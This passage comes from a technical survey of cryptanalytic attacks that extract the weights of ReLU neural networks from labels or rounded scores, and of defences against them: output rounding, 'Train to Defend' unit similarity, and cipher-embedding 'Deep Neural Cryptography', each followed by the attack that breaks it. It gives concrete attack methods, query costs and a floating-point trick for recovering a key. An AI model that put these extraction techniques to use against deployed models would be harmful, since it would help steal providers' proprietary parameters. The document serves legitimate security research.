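| 2 | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | about 1,480 hours |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | about 1,080 hours for 25 units |

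They stopped at 26 units in the third layer to keep the comparison practical. On a network of the same shape as the 2025 target, they recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the 256 units in the second layer in another 4.2 hours. They estimated that the older method would have taken 94 years for the first layer alone. This test was not a label-only extraction, because they used the target's gradients to find the bends.

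Chen and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. Because units share a kernel, bends from different positions in the image can contribute to one signature. They recovered both convolutional layers of a version of LeNet-5 in under 13 hours, using 2.1 billion queries.

A month later, Ito and colleagues completed the first extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. They replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected. The gradient includes a multiple of a unit's weights only on the unit's active side, and the size and sign of this multiple vary from bend to bend. The angle between the weights and the boundary's normal therefore varies more on the active side.

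For example, let the unit's weights be (1, 0), and let the gradients on its inactive side be (0.1, 1) at one bend and (−0.1, 1) at another. The cosines of their angles with the weights are 0.1 and −0.1. If the unit adds (2, 0) at the first bend and (−2, 0) at the second, the gradients on the active side are (2.1, 1) and (−2.1, 1), and the cosines are 0.9 and −0.9. In deeper layers, the earlier layers distort these angles, so the method corrects for this distortion. It needs no extra queries. In a test that left out units that were always on or always off, the method used 50 bends per unit and found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers of a network with 128 units per layer.

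The complete attack must also reject false signatures. When several bends involve the same piece of the decision boundary, as seen from an intermediate layer, the attacker can mistake that piece's normal for a unit's weights. Ito and colleagues test whether the decision boundary bends where each supposed unit should switch. They use cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights.

The attack extracted classifiers of digits and clothing with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. It recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

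An exact copy would agree on all of these inputs, except any so close to the boundary that rounding decides the label. At 98% agreement, the copy can still label almost 2,000 inputs differently. The test inputs look like static rather than handwriting or clothing, so agreement on real images may be higher or lower. A unit that is almost always off has little effect on a random sample, but it can change the label of an input that switches it on.

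Labels never determine the scores, so Ito and colleagues define success as agreement on labels for a stated distribution of inputs and measure parameter accuracy separately.

### Rounding the scores

A provider that wants to keep its scores useful can round them instead of hiding them. The 2020 attack on raw scores depends on output differences of about 10⁻¹¹, which even light rounding removes. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report from MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests this defence and then develops an attack against it.

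The defence rounds each output to a multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the precision in bits. The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at full precision and in none at 32 bits or below. At 32 bits, rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average, so it appeared to block the attack without making the network less useful.

The new attack measures slopes over longer distances. Suppose the true slope is 3 and the service rounds to two decimals. Between two points 0.002 apart, the output rises by 0.006, which the service reports as 0 or 0.01, so the measured slope is 0 or 5. If the points are 1 apart, the output rises by 3, and rounding changes the measured slope by at most 0.01. With coarser rounding, the attack needs longer intervals, and eventually the linear regions are too small to contain them.

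The table gives the cost of rounding to honest users and the number of successful extractions out of three for two small networks with one hidden layer:

| Bits | Rounding step | Average relative error for users | 20 inputs, 10 units | 40 inputs, 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
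| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 | 0 |

Noman and colleagues conclude that a provider has to round to 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, users still lose only about five parts in a million in precision. But they counted an extraction as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the target's output, which is far from exact recovery. The best copies had errors of about one part in 10,000 at 32 bits. At 18 bits, repeated tests on the smaller network gave errors between 2% and 30%.

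Their own results also cast doubt on the 16-bit limit and on their suggestion that 8 bits is safe. In a single test on a network with two hidden layers of 15 units, the copy's error was 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and the attack failed only at 4 bits.

Rounding may also fail to stop extraction more generally, because an attacker can treat the rounded output as a label, for example "below 0.5" or "0.5 and above". The border between the two answers is a surface on which the exact score is constant, and it bends wherever a unit switches, so the methods for label-only access also apply to rounded scores. The failure at 16 bits is a limit on measuring slopes from rounded answers, and other attacks may still succeed.

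Rounding the weights instead of the outputs gives less protection. The rounded weights still define a piecewise-linear function, and the original attack recovered it at 16 bits but not at 8. An attacker can average out random rounding or added noise, so Noman and colleagues expect these defences mainly to raise the number of queries needed. They suggest combining rounding with query limits. On a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden units, the new attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits. At 16 bits, it used 31.5 million and still failed.

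### Training units to resemble one another

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against exact extraction of neural networks. They change the training so that selected pairs of units learn similar weights. The training objective becomes

task loss + λ · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²,

where the sum covers the selected pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that units with similar weights will switch together, so a jump in the gradient will mix their weights. Because the attacks recover one layer at a time, protecting the first layer is enough to block them at the start. The finished network needs no extra computation. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

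In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the defence worked for a different reason. They examined the critical points of six protected networks and took small steps from each point in 1,571 directions. No step of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer units at once. Two units with similar weights can still switch in different places, so a short enough step crosses only one unit's boundary.

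The attack had failed at the step that groups critical points by unit. For an input of 784 pixels, the original program treats two signatures as a match if about ten of their entries agree, even if the rest differ. This rule is safe for ordinary networks, but it can produce false matches between units that resemble each other, and one false match is enough to merge two groups. In a protected network with 64 units in the first layer, the program made 50,074 false matches and put all 64 units in incorrect groups.

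For example, the signatures (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) agree in three entries out of four, so a rule that asks for three matches would wrongly merge them. If the attacker instead finds the scale factor that best aligns all four entries, a mismatch of 35% remains. Wu and colleagues use this test and also compare the biases at the same scale, which separates units whose boundaries are parallel but in different places. With this change, they recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks, where the original rule had recovered none, and the largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

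They didn't recover the signs or the later layers in this experiment. But the recommended version of the defence protects only the first layer. Making the units identical would not help either, because identical units act as a single unit. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a defence against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

### Building a cipher into a network

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) put cryptography inside the network. A network could then decrypt its input, check whether the input is authorised, or contain a hidden backdoor. The secret key becomes part of the weights, so an attack that extracts the weights reveals the key.

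They first show that the obvious way of writing a cipher as a ReLU network is insecure. Most ciphers begin by combining each input bit x with a key bit k through XOR, an operation that returns 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. For bits, this is the same as

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

But an attacker can also send numbers that are not bits. The inputs −0.1 and 0.1 both give 0.1 if k = 0, but give 1.1 and 0.9 if k = 1. The attacker sees only the final output, but can still test whether small changes in the two directions have the same effect. The code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) recovers all 128 bits of a random key for AES, the most widely used cipher, from 512 pairs of inputs. Another version of the attack works even when inputs are limited to the range from 0 to 1, using 4,096 pairs.

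The defence adds three parts to the network. A steep step turns every input below about a third into 0 and every input above about two thirds into 1. A mask forces the output to zero if any input lies between these limits. A final step cleans up the outputs. The networks in the 2022 hardness proof use a similar design, and security follows in the same way, because an attacker learns nothing more about the key from queries with real numbers than from queries with bits.

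The protection adds a fixed number of layers and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published benchmark, it increased the time to encrypt one block of data by 2.8% and the time for 10,000 blocks by 0.3%.

The security proof assumes that honest users send only zeros and ones, that the attacker cannot see the weights, and that the network computes with exact real numbers. In slides also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir argues that the technique automatically protects all the other weights in the network, because an attacker attempting extraction cannot tell which weights store the key.

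This argument has a gap because the guarantee only limits the attacker to sending bits. That limit protects a cipher, whose key is designed to be hard to find from such queries, but other models have no such property. A linear model, for example, can be recovered completely from inputs of zeros and ones. The defence also doesn't suit a model that accepts continuous values, such as pixel brightness, because any input near the middle of the range would force the output to zero. A provider would first have to encode each value as a string of bits.

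Within months, Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that the assumption of exact arithmetic does not hold. They recovered the key of the protected AES network with 128 queries, using an input value that the first step fails to turn into a bit because of rounding error. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, including 64-bit, so higher precision does not remove the weakness.

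Large inputs show how a step can fail in this way. With exact arithmetic,

3·(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

is 1 for every x above two thirds. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 4,194,304 are spaced 0.25 apart. At x = 4,194,304, the two terms therefore round to 4,194,303.75 and 4,194,303.25, and the result is 1.5. Kim and Lee block their own attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before this step, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure in finite precision.
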